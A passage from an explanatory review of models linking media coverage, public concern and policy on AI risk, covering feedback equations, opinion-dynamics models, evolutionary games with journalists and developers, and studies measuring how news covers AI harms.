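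Roe also shows that random shocks produce slow waves in a system with a long response time. One index of North Pacific temperatures appears to swing over decades, yet a simple process with a response time of 1.6 years and random yearly shocks reproduces it well. Half of the variation in such a process comes from waves that last at least 2π (about 6.3) times its response time. With a response time of 18 months, roughly that of the small model, those waves would last nine years or more. A steady two-year climb in concern about AI could therefore result from many small, unrelated events.

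An event ten times as large produces a path ten times as high, but the alarm fades with the same half-life. Lai, Liang and Huang (2026), in *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, make the same point with a model that couples public trust in government AI to controversies about it. In their model, a scandal moves trust and controversy away from their resting levels, but only a change in the coefficients can turn a system that recovers into one that does not. In coverage of AI risk, newspapers might cause such a change by hiring permanent AI reporters, which would raise *a* or *b*. If concern jumped after an accident and never came back down, a modeller should look for a change of that kind, or for a lasting input, before attributing the lasting rise to the accident alone.

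### Adding policy

Rules accumulate over years, so continuous time is more convenient for them than monthly steps. A prime marks the rate at which a quantity changes:

*C′* = −δ*C* + *u* − *hP*

*P′* = *kC*

Concern fades by itself at the rate δ. The constant *u* replaces the coverage equation and stands for a steady supply of alarming news about a danger that does not go away. Each unit of policy, *P*, lowers concern by *h*, following the thermostat idea from political science. Politicians add rules at a rate *k* for each unit of concern.

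Policy stops changing only when *C* is zero, which means concern has returned exactly to its baseline, however alarming the news still is. At that point *u* must equal *hP*, so policy settles at *u*/*h*.

Engineers call this integral feedback, because the level of policy is the running total of past concern. It's also common in living cells. *Evolutionary Tradeoffs between Economy and Effectiveness in Biological Homeostasis Systems* (Szekely, Sheftel et al., 2013) describes how heat damages proteins in the bacterium *E. coli*, and the cell makes repair proteins until the damage returns to its usual level. A biologist who measured only the damage would not know that the cell was still hot, but the number of repair proteins would show it.

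Likewise, low concern need not mean low risk. The two equations don't require the rules to make AI safer, because *h* measures only how much the rules reassure people. A law that prevented accidents would also lower *u*, but concern would return to zero even without that effect. Lai and colleagues similarly caution that trust may recover because someone repaired the harm or because the people who complained gave up.

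Concern returns exactly to its baseline only if the rules never lose force. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations* notes a matching condition in cells, where the controlling molecule must break down at a rate that does not depend on how much of it there is. If the rules instead lose 1% of their force every month as technology makes them outdated, and δ, *h*, *k* and *u* are all 0.1, concern settles at 0.09 above its baseline, compared with 1 if there were no policy.

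Policy can also make concern swing. Looking for solutions that grow or shrink at a rate *r* gives *r*² + δ*r* + *hk* = 0, and therefore

*r* = (−δ ± √(δ² − 4*hk*)) / 2

When *hk* exceeds δ²/4, the number under the root is negative and the solutions oscillate. This happens when politicians act quickly and rules reassure people strongly, compared with how fast concern would fade on its own. The earlier model of coverage and concern can't oscillate, because the effects of coverage on concern and of concern on coverage have the same sign.

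With all four constants at 0.1 and rules that do not wear out, *hk* (0.01) is greater than δ²/4 (0.0025), so concern and policy swing. Concern peaks at 0.55 after a year, returns to its baseline after three, and then stays below it for another three. Policy overshoots its final level of 1 by 16%, because politicians keep adding rules as long as concern is above its baseline. The equations assume they then repeal the excess. If they never repeal anything, concern stays 0.16 below its baseline permanently.

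These swings shrink over time, but a delay between public concern and the rules that respond to it can prevent that. The swings persist if the delay is about 11.5 months and grow if it is longer. Many laws take more than a year, so a model that leaves out the delay may miss the system's most important behaviour.

### More realistic versions

The equations so far are linear, so doubling the input doubles the output. But newspapers have a limited number of pages, and people can't become more than completely worried. Linear models fail most clearly near the threshold. In one simulation by Lai and colleagues, trust left its meaningful range slightly before the system became unstable.

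One remedy is saturation, where each further rise has less effect. Mohammed and Alsammani (2026), in *Long-term Coexistence of Epidemics and Risk Awareness*, use it for public awareness of a disease:

*A′* = ρ*I*(1 − *A*) − ω*A*

Awareness, *A*, runs from 0 to 1. It rises with the share of people infected, *I*, but the factor (1 − *A*) slows the rise as awareness nears its maximum. The term ω*A* represents fatigue, as people get used to the danger or tire of precautions.

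Replacing *gM* with *gM*(1 − *C*), where 1 is the highest possible concern, adds the same factor to the small model. If *b* is 1, the loop gain is 2, and the linear model would grow forever. With saturation, coverage settles at 1 and concern at 0.5. Any event, large or small, eventually leads to these levels, and its size affects only how soon the system reaches them.

In saturating models a small change in feedback can make a large difference to the outcome. Leonard, Lipsitz and colleagues (2021), in *The nonlinear feedback dynamics of asymmetric political polarization*, model the ideological position, *x*, of each party's members in the US Congress. Leaving out the influence of the other party, their equation is

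τ*x′* = tanh(α*x*) − *x* + *b*

Here τ sets the pace, *b* is a small built-in lean to the left or right (not the *b* of the coverage equation), and α is how strongly a party's position reinforces itself. The tanh function provides the saturation by flattening out at −1 and 1. With a lean of 0.01, a party that starts at 0.3 settles near 0.1 when α is 0.9, and near 0.55 when α is 1.1. The critical value of α is 1, where the reinforcing and balancing effects are equal.

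Their full equation can also model two partisan publics. It subtracts a multiple of the other party's position inside the tanh, which moves each side away from the other. For AI, a modeller could give Republicans and Democrats their own levels of concern and let each respond to different media. If concern rose among one party's voters and fell by as much among the other's, a model with a single *C* would show no change. Leonard and colleagues found that self-reinforcement within each party explained the history of Congress better than moving away from the other side, which would have pushed the parties apart more evenly than the record shows. Their evidence concerns legislators, so it only hints at how voters behave.

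*Emergence of news waves* (Waldherr, 2014) simulates 100 journalists who choose among events on three competing topics. Each journalist ignores events whose news value is below a personal threshold. Coverage raises the news value of later events on the same topic, which draws in other journalists. But reporting on a topic day after day raises a journalist's threshold for it, so the wave eventually ends. These behaviors were enough to produce the familiar rise and fall of an issue, even without campaigners staging events.

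In a later chapter, *Modelling issue-attention dynamics in a hybrid media system* (2018), Waldherr added 300 more speakers with more varied thresholds to represent social media, which made large collective waves less likely. This suggests that a single value of *b* estimated from 1980s newspapers might be too high for today's media, although studies of real online attention conflict on whether its peaks are lower or higher.

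Fatigue can enter the small model in two ways. Worried people may calm down sooner, which lowers *d*, or they may react less to the next story, which lowers *g*. Halving *g* to 0.05 halves the loop gain but does not change how fast existing concern fades. A modeller could represent weariness after false alarms by letting *g* fall as past coverage accumulates.

Salience needs its own equation if it fades faster than concern. Suppose coverage raises salience as much as it raises concern, but only 60% of salience persists from month to month. After the event in the table, salience peaks in month 3 and has lost half of its gain by month 6, when concern is still close to its maximum. A poll on concern in month 6 would therefore overstate the pressure on politicians.

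The caution of AI companies can be a fourth variable, alongside coverage, concern and policy. It rises with concern or political pressure, and it affects coverage in two opposite ways. Careful companies may have fewer accidents for journalists to report, but they may also publish warnings or delay products, and both make news.

Roe's rule for combining such loops is to add their gains, never their multipliers. If the effect of fewer accidents dominates the loop through company caution and gives it a gain of −0.3, the total gain falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and the multiplier falls from 1.67 to 1.11. If the effect of the warnings dominates and the loop's gain is +0.3, the total gain rises to 0.7 and the multiplier rises to 3.33. Without knowing the sign of this loop, a modeller can't tell whether cautious companies calm the public or alarm it.

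### Individuals instead of averages

Every equation so far treats the public, or a party, as one person with an average level of worry. The alternative is to give each person an opinion and a rule for changing it.

In the oldest of these models, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, people repeatedly average one another's opinions:

next opinion of person *i* = *w*ᵢ₁*x*₁ + *w*ᵢ₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ᵢₙ*x*ₙ

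Here *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are everyone's present opinions, and the weights *w*, which add up to 1, are how much person *i* trusts each person, including themselves. If everyone influences everyone else, directly or through others, and gives their own opinion some weight, the whole group ends up agreeing.

*Opinion dynamics on non-sparse networks with community structure* (2024) contrasts DeGroot's averaging with a model in which people reject opinions too far from their own, named after Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause. Their rule, as *On the Convergence of an Opinion-Action Coevolution Model with Bounded Confidence* (2026) sets it out, is

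next opinion of person *i* = the average of all *x*ⱼ for which |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| ≤ ε

The number ε is the confidence bound, the largest difference of opinion that a person will still take into account.

Suppose five people rate their worry about AI at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. Under DeGroot's rule with equal weights, they all move to 0.46. Under Hegselmann and Krause's rule with a bound of 0.28, the first three settle at 0.2 and the other two at 0.85, and neither group ever influences the other. The average is 0.46 in both cases, so someone who saw only the average could not tell agreement from a lasting split.

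If a sixth person joins at 0.55, they are close enough to 0.3 and 0.8 to connect the two groups, and after seven rounds all six agree at about 0.46. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, describes the change from separate clusters to consensus as irregular, so widening the bound does not always bring people closer to agreement. In some versions of the model, when people change their minds quickly, those in the middle move away before they can connect the extremes.

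The bound would also change the effect of the news. If a newspaper were treated as another voice with an opinion of 0.95, it would influence only the two people who were already worried. The effect of coverage on concern, *g*, would then depend on how many people's opinions were within the bound of the newspaper's, and would change as opinions moved.

When everyone has the same bound, ε, opinions settle in a finite number of steps, and any two people then either agree or are more than ε apart. *Heterogeneous Hegselmann-Krause Dynamics Need Not Converge* (2026) examines how opinions can fail to settle when the bounds differ from person to person, as they surely do in real life. *Ordinal Hegselmann-Krause Systems* (2026) calls averaging often unrealistic and studies rules based on the median instead. Someone whose circle holds the opinions 0.2, 0.25 and 0.45 would move to 0.25 under a median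 rule and to 0.3 under an averaging one. The median rule therefore reduces the influence of a single alarmed friend.

Whether a model of AI opinion needs to include who influences whom depends on what the model is for. Lai and colleagues ran their model with ten people, using a variant of DeGroot's rule in which people are also pulled back towards their first opinion. They compared a random network, a network of two groups with few links between them, and a network built around one influential person. The final gap in trust between the two groups was about 0.11, compared with 0.01 in the random network. Yet the system became unstable at almost the same point in all three networks. A model of average opinion could therefore have predicted whether alarm dies out, though not who stays alarmed. This result holds only where the memory of past controversies dominates the system. Where people's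 influence on one another matters more, whether alarm fades can depend on the shape of the network.

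## How do existing models of AI governance include media and the public?

Most published models of AI governance start from the incentives of developers, regulators and users. They include the media as an influence on those incentives, and only a few treat media coverage or public concern as a separate variable.

Many of these models use evolutionary game theory, which studies populations whose members each follow a strategy. A member's payoff depends on what everyone else does, and members tend to copy strategies that pay better, so those strategies spread. If *x* is the share of a population using one of two strategies, the usual equation is

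*x′* = *x*(1 − *x*) × (payoff of that strategy − payoff of the other)

Suppose safe AI products earn their developers 2 units more than unsafe ones. The share of developers building safe products then grows at a rate of 0.18 when it is 10%, and at 0.5 when it is 50%. Growth is slow at first because there are few successful examples to copy. The model assumes that nobody plans ahead, which is reasonable for a crowd of users but less so for a handful of large AI companies that employ people to plan.

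### Journalists as players

*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) treats the media as players with their own interests. These players, called commentators, include journalists and other opinion leaders. Each game has one player from each of four populations.

| Player | Choice | Possible gains | Possible costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commentator | Investigate before recommending, or recommend without investigating | Reputation for being right | The investigation, or lost reputation for being wrong |
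| User | Follow the commentator's advice, or never adopt AI | The benefit of a safe product | A smaller benefit, or harm, from an unsafe one |
| Developer | Build a safe product or an unsafe one | Revenue when users adopt it | The extra cost of safety, or a fine |
| Regulator | Regulate effectively or not | Revenue when users adopt AI, such as a tax on sales, and a reward for catching unsafe developers | Audits and the work of imposing fines |

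Commentators do better by investigating when

*ypR* > *K*

Here *y* is the share of users who follow their advice, and *p* is the chance that their advice is wrong if they don't investigate. *R* is the reputation they gain by being right plus the reputation they lose by being wrong, and *K* is the cost of investigating.

Suppose uninvestigated advice is no better than a coin toss, every user follows it, and *R* is 2. The left side is then 1, so an investigation that costs 0.5 is worthwhile and one that costs 5 is not. If only 40% of users follow the advice, the left side falls to 0.4 and neither investigation is worthwhile. Good reporting needs an audience, and users have more reason to listen when the reporting is good, so reporting quality and audience size form a reinforcing loop.

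Balabanova and colleagues analyse two versions of the game. In one, commentators investigate developers and warn users about unsafe products. Unsafe developers then sell nothing, so building safe products is more profitable as long as the revenue exceeds the extra cost of safety. With no unsafe developers left to catch, regulators stop paying for effective regulation. The result is a stable state with thorough reporting, trusting users, safe products and inactive regulators. The paper's list of stable states instead includes a combination with unsafe products and active regulators, but this contradicts its table of stability conditions.

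If unsafe AI does its users net harm, the system can also be stable in a much worse state, where nobody listens to commentators, no commentator investigates and every product is unsafe. A single commentator who began to investigate would bear the full cost and reach no audience. Raising the reputational rewards for good journalism would not help, because commentators cannot build a reputation without readers.

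In the other version, commentators investigate regulators, and users adopt AI only if they hear that the regulator is doing its job. All four groups can then keep cooperating if investigation is worthwhile for commentators, the fine is larger than the extra cost of safety, and regulators gain more from AI adoption than effective regulation costs them. In the paper's examples, adoption is worth 4 to a regulator, so the groups can't keep cooperating when effective regulation costs 5.

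Coverage therefore affects policy in opposite ways in the two versions, because good reporting on products makes regulation unnecessary and good reporting on regulators sustains it. Counting stories without separating these two kinds would mix the effects.

Two assumptions in Balabanova and colleagues' model favour the media: investigations always find the truth, and commentators lose reputation when they are wrong. In simulations with 100 members in each population and costly investigations, factual reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased when little reputation was at stake. The researchers call the high cost the less realistic case, but they don't estimate the cost of a real investigation.

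They also had language models play the game. Four copies of the same model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large, took the four roles. Each prompt described the situation and listed the payoffs for all 16 combinations of choices, and each copy had to answer "Option A" or "Option B". The copies could not communicate and played only one round.

The commentators chose to investigate whenever the reward for being right was large enough. When that reward was zero, a larger penalty for being wrong made them more willing to investigate. Developers mostly chose safety when commentators were investigating them. Regulators mostly chose not to regulate, both in the version where commentators investigate developers and in the version where they investigate regulators. This matches the theory only in the first version. GPT-4o investigated more often than Mistral Large.

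This is weak evidence about real journalists. The prompts supplied the payoffs, so a language model could match the theory by comparing numbers. There was also only one round, so no one could copy a successful strategy, which is the process the theory describes.

### Reputation without a regulator

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, by some of the same researchers, removes the regulator from the model. One of its motivating examples is from 2024, when a Google search feature suggested putting glue on pizza and Google adjusted it after widespread ridicule.

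In this model, users choose between two media outlets of fixed quality, which are not players themselves. The paid outlet is usually right about whether a product is safe, and the free one guesses at random. Users can also adopt every product or none. An unsafe product harms its user more than a safe one benefits them.

More accurate coverage makes safety more profitable for developers. Suppose every user follows the good outlet, which is right with probability *q*. A safe developer then makes a sale with probability *q*, and an unsafe one with probability 1 − *q*. If a sale is worth 0.4, as in the paper's main simulations, being safe is more profitable than being unsafe when the extra cost of safety is less than 0.4 × (2*q* − 1). That limit is 0.32 when the outlet is right 90% of the time and 0.08 when it is right 60% of the time. At 50% the limit is zero, so the free outlet gives developers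 no reason to be safe, however many people read it.

In the simulations with 90% accurate reporting, safe development survived only when its extra cost was below about 0.25 and the price of good reporting was below about 0.35. Less accurate reporting lowered both limits. The price limit looks too high. A safe product gives the user a payoff of 0.4, and under the paper's payoffs a 90% accurate outlet is never the best choice at a price above 0.32, however harmful unsafe products are. Both limits are best treated as approximate positions on a chart.

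Safety can collapse even when both costs are low. In one example, the price is 0.05 and the user of an unsafe product loses 0.8. The payoffs imply that paying for the good outlet is the best choice only while between about 30% and 88% of developers are safe. People do better by avoiding AI altogether if fewer are safe, and by adopting everything without checking if more are.

The upper limit produces a cycle. Good reporting makes most products safe, so users stop paying for it and trust every product. Developers then start making unsafe products, and good reporting becomes valuable again. This is balancing feedback with a lag, and a state in which every user adopts the products and every developer makes them safe cannot last. Equations for coverage and concern could include the same effect by letting readers' demand for news about AI risk fall after a long quiet period.

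The lower limit produces the collapse. In the same example, safety takes 0.2 from a developer's payoff, and developers gain from it overall only when more than 62.5% of users follow the good outlet, but only 25% do when the simulation starts. Safe developers therefore become rarer at first, while the outlet gains followers. When 50% of developers were safe at the start, the outlet gained enough followers in time and the cycle began. When 45% were safe, it did not, and the system ended with unsafe products that nobody used.

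The researchers repeated the calculation with their main settings from about 1.17 million starting points, and the system collapsed in this way in 38.6% of them. The cooperation rate averaged 0.54 across all starting points, where 1 would mean that every developer is safe and every user adopts.

The collapse was not permanent in a version with 100 users and 50 developers who occasionally tried a strategy at random. Populations that began with no cooperation reached high levels of it. A few developers who build safe products before it pays, or a few readers who subscribe out of curiosity, can be enough to restart the cycle.

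The model leaves out much of how people get news. Each user in the model follows one outlet, while real readers see many that contradict one another. The model's outlets also have no bias for or against AI. Only users who pay learn anything, although a real newspaper's findings usually spread within hours to people who never bought a copy. Free copying would make good information cheaper for users, but it could also leave nobody paying for the investigation.

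*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) looks at the same complacency from the user's side. It defines trust as checking less often and models users and developers interacting over many rounds. As an illustration, suppose a sale is worth 4 to a developer, safety costs 0.5, and there are ten rounds and no fines. If users check every time, they leave after one unsafe round, so an unsafe developer averages 0.4 per round, while a safe one makes 3.5. If users never check, an unsafe developer makes 4 every round, and safety would pay only if there were a penalty of more than 0.5 per round.

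The analysis finds three long-run outcomes: unsafe AI that nobody uses, unsafe AI that most people use, and safe AI that most people use. The last arises when penalties exceed the extra cost of safety and checking is easy enough for users to do at least occasionally. Commentators are not separate players in the model, and media effects are part of its fixed payoffs and penalties. The model can therefore show why easy checking is valuable, but not whether journalists would provide it.

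### A map of the whole system

A team at the 2026 AI Safety Camp, an online research programme, tried to include far more of the system. WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues, in *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, arrange it in three layers. "Reality" contains the technology and the market, "perception" contains present and future harms, and "response" contains the politics that leads to regulation. An arrow runs from response back to reality, because regulation limits what companies can build. Four groups of causal links drive the model:

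- More capable AI provides better research tools and attracts investment, which makes AI more capable still.
- More capable AI also helps safety researchers, but it is harder to control.
- Present harms and the growing risk of losing control build public grievance, which leads to regulation that slows capability.
- Activists speed up the conversion of harm into regulation, and industry obstructs it.

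None of these includes coverage as a separate quantity. Incidents affect grievance directly, so the model cannot represent a newsroom that ignores an accident or reports on a minor one for weeks. Unlike the games, the model does include a public that can demand rules as well as refuse products.

WillPetillo and colleagues measure everything on a scale from 0 to 1. A capability of 1 means "full AGI" (artificial general intelligence), where many of the model's assumptions no longer hold. The common scale makes the arithmetic easier, but the numbers have no units. A grievance level of 0.4 doesn't correspond to any particular poll result, so it is hard to know what observation would prove it wrong.

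They also replace separate incidents with a smooth "incident rate", close to the expected harm, though they acknowledge that real incidents are often headline events at unpredictable intervals. The difference matters if politicians respond only to a crisis. Suppose a legislature passes a law when grievance exceeds 0.5. If grievance is at 0.1 for three months and jumps to 0.9 in the fourth, the legislature passes a law. It would never do so if grievance stayed at 0.3, even though the average is the same.

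The clearest result comes from a small side model of a growing capacity and something that limits it. WillPetillo and colleagues report that growth levels off only if the gap between the two turns into new limits faster than capacity accelerates. One simple pair of equations reproduces this. Let *K* be capability, *L* the limits on it, and *K* − *L* the gap:

*K′* = *a*(*K* − *L*)

*L′* = *c*(*K* − *L*)

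Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the gap changes at a rate of (*a* − *c*) times its size. If *c* is larger than *a*, the gap shrinks to zero and capability levels off. If they are equal, the gap stays the same and capability grows linearly. If *c* is smaller, both the gap and capability grow exponentially.

Capability may still level off too late. If there are no limits at the start, capability ends at its starting value multiplied by *c*/(*c* − *a*). Suppose it starts at 0.1 and *a* is 0.2 a year. With *c* at 0.3, capability stops at 0.3. With *c* at 0.22, it stops at 1.1, which is past full AGI on the model's scale. The limits stop growth in both cases, but in the second they do so only after the point that a campaign for a pause would be trying to avoid.

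This threshold follows from the equations and would hold whatever *K* and *L* stood for. Its relevance to AI depends on whether regulation responds to the gap at all, and on the values of *a* and *c*, which nobody has measured. WillPetillo and colleagues draw practical advice from the larger model. For example, they suggest that transparency laws may be valuable, even if they seem weak, because they help governments respond sooner to an incident. That advice depends less on exact values, since a shorter delay helps across a wide range of them.

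Critics of system dynamics often argue that putting exact numbers on poorly understood ideas makes them look settled. WillPetillo and colleagues reply that being specific is not the same as being confident, and that "honest specificity generates uncertainty rather than suppressing it." The team overlooked vague assumptions until it had to calculate with them, and then found them uncomfortable.

The reply is convincing for people who build a model, but a reader who sees only the finished graph hasn't had the experience of building it. The graph is also limited as evidence because the team reconsidered the model's logic when the output looked implausible. A plausible output is therefore partly a result of their own expectations.

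Sensitivity analysis, which means varying the numbers systematically to see which conclusions hold, would have helped. WillPetillo and colleagues call it the natural next step but say they lacked the time and tools. It matters because, in the small model, lowering *c* by about a quarter, from 0.3 to 0.22, nearly quadrupled the final level of capability.

### Linear models of attention and trust

The Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, models media coverage, public concern and policy much more simply, with three linear equations and incidents as the outside input. The page does not derive its coefficients, so they are illustrative rather than estimated.

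It also lists three steady states, but its equations can't have exactly three. In a steady state, all three rates of change are zero, which for a fixed level of incidents gives three linear equations with three unknowns. These normally have one solution, and in special cases none or infinitely many. They can't have exactly three because if two different states were steady, every state on the line between them would be steady too.

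With no incidents, policy in the steady state must be 0, not the 0.2 given on the page. Every remaining term in the equations is a multiple of coverage, concern or policy, so setting all three to zero solves the equations.

The mistake could mislead readers about how long a scandal's effects last. With three steady states, a large enough scandal could move a country permanently from weak rules to strong ones, whereas in a stable linear system the effects of a single scandal eventually fade. A constant term for older laws could explain a policy level of 0.2, but the system would still have only one steady state. Several steady states require a nonlinear element, such as saturation combined with strong self-reinforcement.

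Lai and colleagues avoid this problem by deriving the resting point and the condition for stability from their equations. In their simulations, controversy fades when the share of past controversy that people remember, plus the extent to which each controversy sets off more, is less than about 1. If the first is 0.5, the system recovers when the second is 0.4 but not when it is 0.6.

This condition doesn't depend on how much people initially trust the institutions that use AI. High trust can therefore be less stable than low trust. A publicity campaign that raised only initial trust would raise the level to which trust returns but would not make recovery more certain.

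Lai and colleagues assume that more trust produces more controversy, because their model uses trust partly as a measure of how much attention AI receives. They call this a modelling choice, not an empirical finding. This assumption is harder to accept than their others, because it makes one variable stand for both confidence and attention, although people can trust a system they never think about.

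### Where the models disagree

| Model | What it assumes | What it derives |
|---|---|---|
| Balabanova and colleagues | Investigations find the truth, and mistakes cost commentators their reputation | When investigation pays, and whether it replaces regulation |
| *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* | Users pay for news from outlets of fixed accuracy | Cycles of trust and carelessness, or collapse |
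| Bashir and colleagues | Penalties and the cost of checking are fixed | Which of three long-run outcomes follows |
| WillPetillo and colleagues | The causal links and settings that the team finds plausible | Paths of capability, harm and regulation |
| Lai and colleagues | Trust and controversy affect each other at fixed strengths | The exact condition for recovery |
| Longterm Wiki | Coefficients without a derivation | One steady state for each level of incidents |

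The models differ most in how a damaging news story affects developers. In the games, the developer loses customers directly. In the AI Safety Camp model, harm makes the public angry, which affects companies only after politicians act. Losing customers can affect a developer quickly and without any law, but it works only for dangers that customers can avoid by not buying. Refusing to use a chatbot protects a person from its medical advice, but not from a cyberattack that a stranger carries out with it. A model that covers misuse and loss of control therefore needs the slower route through politics.

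That route depends on salience, but none of the models has a separate variable for it, so they cannot show other issues taking priority over worry about AI.

The effect of scandals on companies is also unsettled. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists, as a question for future research, how publicised failures change developers' incentives. In the games, the effect depends on the values that modellers set in advance for a sale, a fine or a bad review. An AI company that earns most of its revenue from long business contracts might lose very little from a week of bad press, while one that depends on monthly subscriptions could lose customers within days.

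## How do news media cover AI risk, and does coverage change opinion?

A model of coverage and concern needs a monthly figure for coverage, *M*, and estimates of how strongly each affects the other. Researchers have counted and sorted hundreds of thousands of AI articles, but only a few have tested whether such articles change people's opinions.

### How researchers measure coverage

The simplest way to measure coverage is to count the articles that contain chosen words, such as "artificial intelligence". That count also rises when newspapers publish more of everything, so some researchers divide it by the total amount of news published in the same period to get AI's share. The share is better for comparing coverage of AI with coverage of other issues, while the count is closer to the number of stories a reader could come across. For television, researchers usually count mentions in captions.

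Search data measure what the audience looks for, though they are sometimes used as a stand-in for coverage. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the much-publicised warnings of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. A modeller who used searches as *M* would have missed most of the 2023 extinction coverage.

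Researchers can use keywords to find articles about AI, but not to determine which danger an article describes. Some researchers look only at headlines. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, for example, examines 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025. This takes little work, but it misses warnings that appear only in the body of an article. The alternative is to have people or a language model read the full text.

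*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* is based on a small fraction of the articles its researchers found. They searched GDELT, a database of online news, for 41 AI-related terms and found about 1.2 million English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024. They kept 163,314 from national news outlets with a rating for political leaning. Paywalls and dead links then cut the sample to 42,853 articles in 27 countries, so it under-represents newspapers that charge their readers. The language model GPT-4o found harms of AI in 16,312 of these articles and summarised each in a sentence.

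Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries by hand and agreed with each other almost perfectly. GPT-4o did much worse on the same summaries, with an average F1 score of 0.60 across the categories. F1 combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its finds that are right, and a perfect score is 1. GPT-4o also put about 15% of the summaries in a plainly irrelevant category. The researchers therefore reported only the six of twelve categories in which it had found at least 70% of the true cases.

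Errors of this kind partly cancel out in a total, because missed cases lower the count and false positives raise it. Suppose a classifier finds 70% of the true cases, and 65% of the cases it flags are correct. The true number is then about 93% of the reported one (0.65/0.70). A steady error like this would not harm a model much, since *M* would still rise and fall at the right times. But an error that changed as journalists adopted new vocabulary would look like a change in coverage.

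### Which risks make the news

Extinction and loss of control are a small part of AI news. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, 7.24% of the articles that reported harm reported an "existential" one, a category that includes human extinction, AI systems that escape control and AI that works against human interests. That is about 1,180 articles, or 2.8% of all AI articles in the sample. Of the articles that reported harm, 50.6% covered harms to society, mainly economic damage and political deception, and 32.9% covered legal matters and rights, such as privacy and discrimination. Environmental harm was the least common of the six categories, at 1.86%. An article could count in several categories.

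The share of articles on AI harms that mentioned existential risk was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%, and lowest in Africa. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles on harms, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets. Left-leaning outlets mentioned environmental harm more often, in 2.4% of such articles, compared with 0.7% for right-leaning outlets.

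The same team compared six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, using 12,385 articles on harms, all published in the same period. The harms were sorted into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks. GPT-4o did better with these categories, with an average F1 score of 0.90 on 300 hand-sorted harms. For each of four categories, the table gives the percentage of each country's articles on harms that mentioned it.

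| Country | Economic, social and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37.3 | 31.1 | 20.2 | 19.5 |
| United Kingdom | 36.8 | 38.0 | 21.2 | 18.4 |
| Australia | 34.5 | 38.6 | 20.5 | 21.9 |
| South Africa | 44.6 | 32.5 | 24.2 | 18.9 |
| India | 28.9 | 34.5 | 15.5 | 16.4 |
| Israel | 25.1 | 34.9 | 25.9 | 15.4 |

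A model fitted to American news would start with too little coverage of malicious use for Britain or Australia, and too much coverage of economic harm for India or Israel.

US outlets on the left and right often covered the same category of harm with different stories. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of right-leaning outlets' articles on harms and 24.9% of left-leaning outlets'. Examples in right-leaning outlets included Google's Gemini drawing the founding fathers as people of colour, while those in left-leaning outlets included mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a facial recognition error. Readers of both might tell a pollster that they worry about biased AI, yet want opposite remedies.

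The category for failures and limitations of AI systems has a similar problem. It appeared in a fifth of the American articles on harms, but those in left-leaning outlets were mostly about unreliable products, such as a chatbot whose safeguards are easy to break, and those in right-leaning outlets were mostly about human extinction. The figure therefore does not necessarily contradict the small share for existential risk, and a modeller interested in loss of control would have to separate the two kinds of story before using it.

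Both studies give totals for the whole period of nearly three years, while a dynamic model needs monthly figures. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) follows coverage over time. It sorts media reports of AI incidents into 14 themes, including deepfakes, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and finds that some take up a growing share of the reports, some a shrinking share, and others come and go. A theme's share can shrink even when the number of reports on it stays the same. For example, if deepfakes and cyberattacks were the only themes, and reports on deepfakes doubled from 100 to 200 a month while reports on cyberattacks stayed at 100, the share for cyberattacks would fall from a half to a third.

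The evidence on recent trends in coverage of extinction risk is mostly observers' impressions. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) said the topic had been everywhere in 2023 but had since dropped out of conversation. Six months later, Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, complained that the press had covered little else for weeks. The 2.8% figure is an average for 2022 to 2024, so it is probably far too low for September 2026.

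### Separating cause from effect

In *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, King (2019) lists three obstacles to measuring how news affects opinion. Researchers can seldom randomly assign who sees which news. Outlets compete for readers, so readers' opinions may also influence coverage. And people talk to each other, so a story can reach those who never saw it, which makes comparisons with them unreliable.

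Surveys that ask about media habits can't easily show whether coverage changes opinion. Li, Zheng and Xu (2025), in *Ingredients of “a confusing cocktail”*, surveyed 981 American adults and found that trust best predicted opinions of AI, followed by how people cope with a perceived threat from AI, then media use, then knowledge. Media use may well affect opinions, but people who are already worried about AI may also read more about it.

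In an experiment published in 2017, Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White persuaded 48 mostly small American outlets to publish stories on agreed subjects, such as immigration or climate, at randomly chosen times. Over the following week, the stories led to extra Twitter posts on those subjects, totalling about 63% of a normal day's volume. This is good evidence that coverage makes people talk about a subject, but it doesn't show whether they became more worried, and AI was not the focus.

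Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, ran an experiment in a representative American survey. They randomly varied what a message about AI said and who delivered it, then measured support for regulating AI. Varying the two separately helps distinguish the effect of a warning's content from the effect of trust in the messenger. A model would attribute the first effect to coverage and the second partly to politics. The messages concerned racial bias, automation of jobs and the social effects of language models, so the experiment can't be used to estimate the effect of stories about extinction.

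### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

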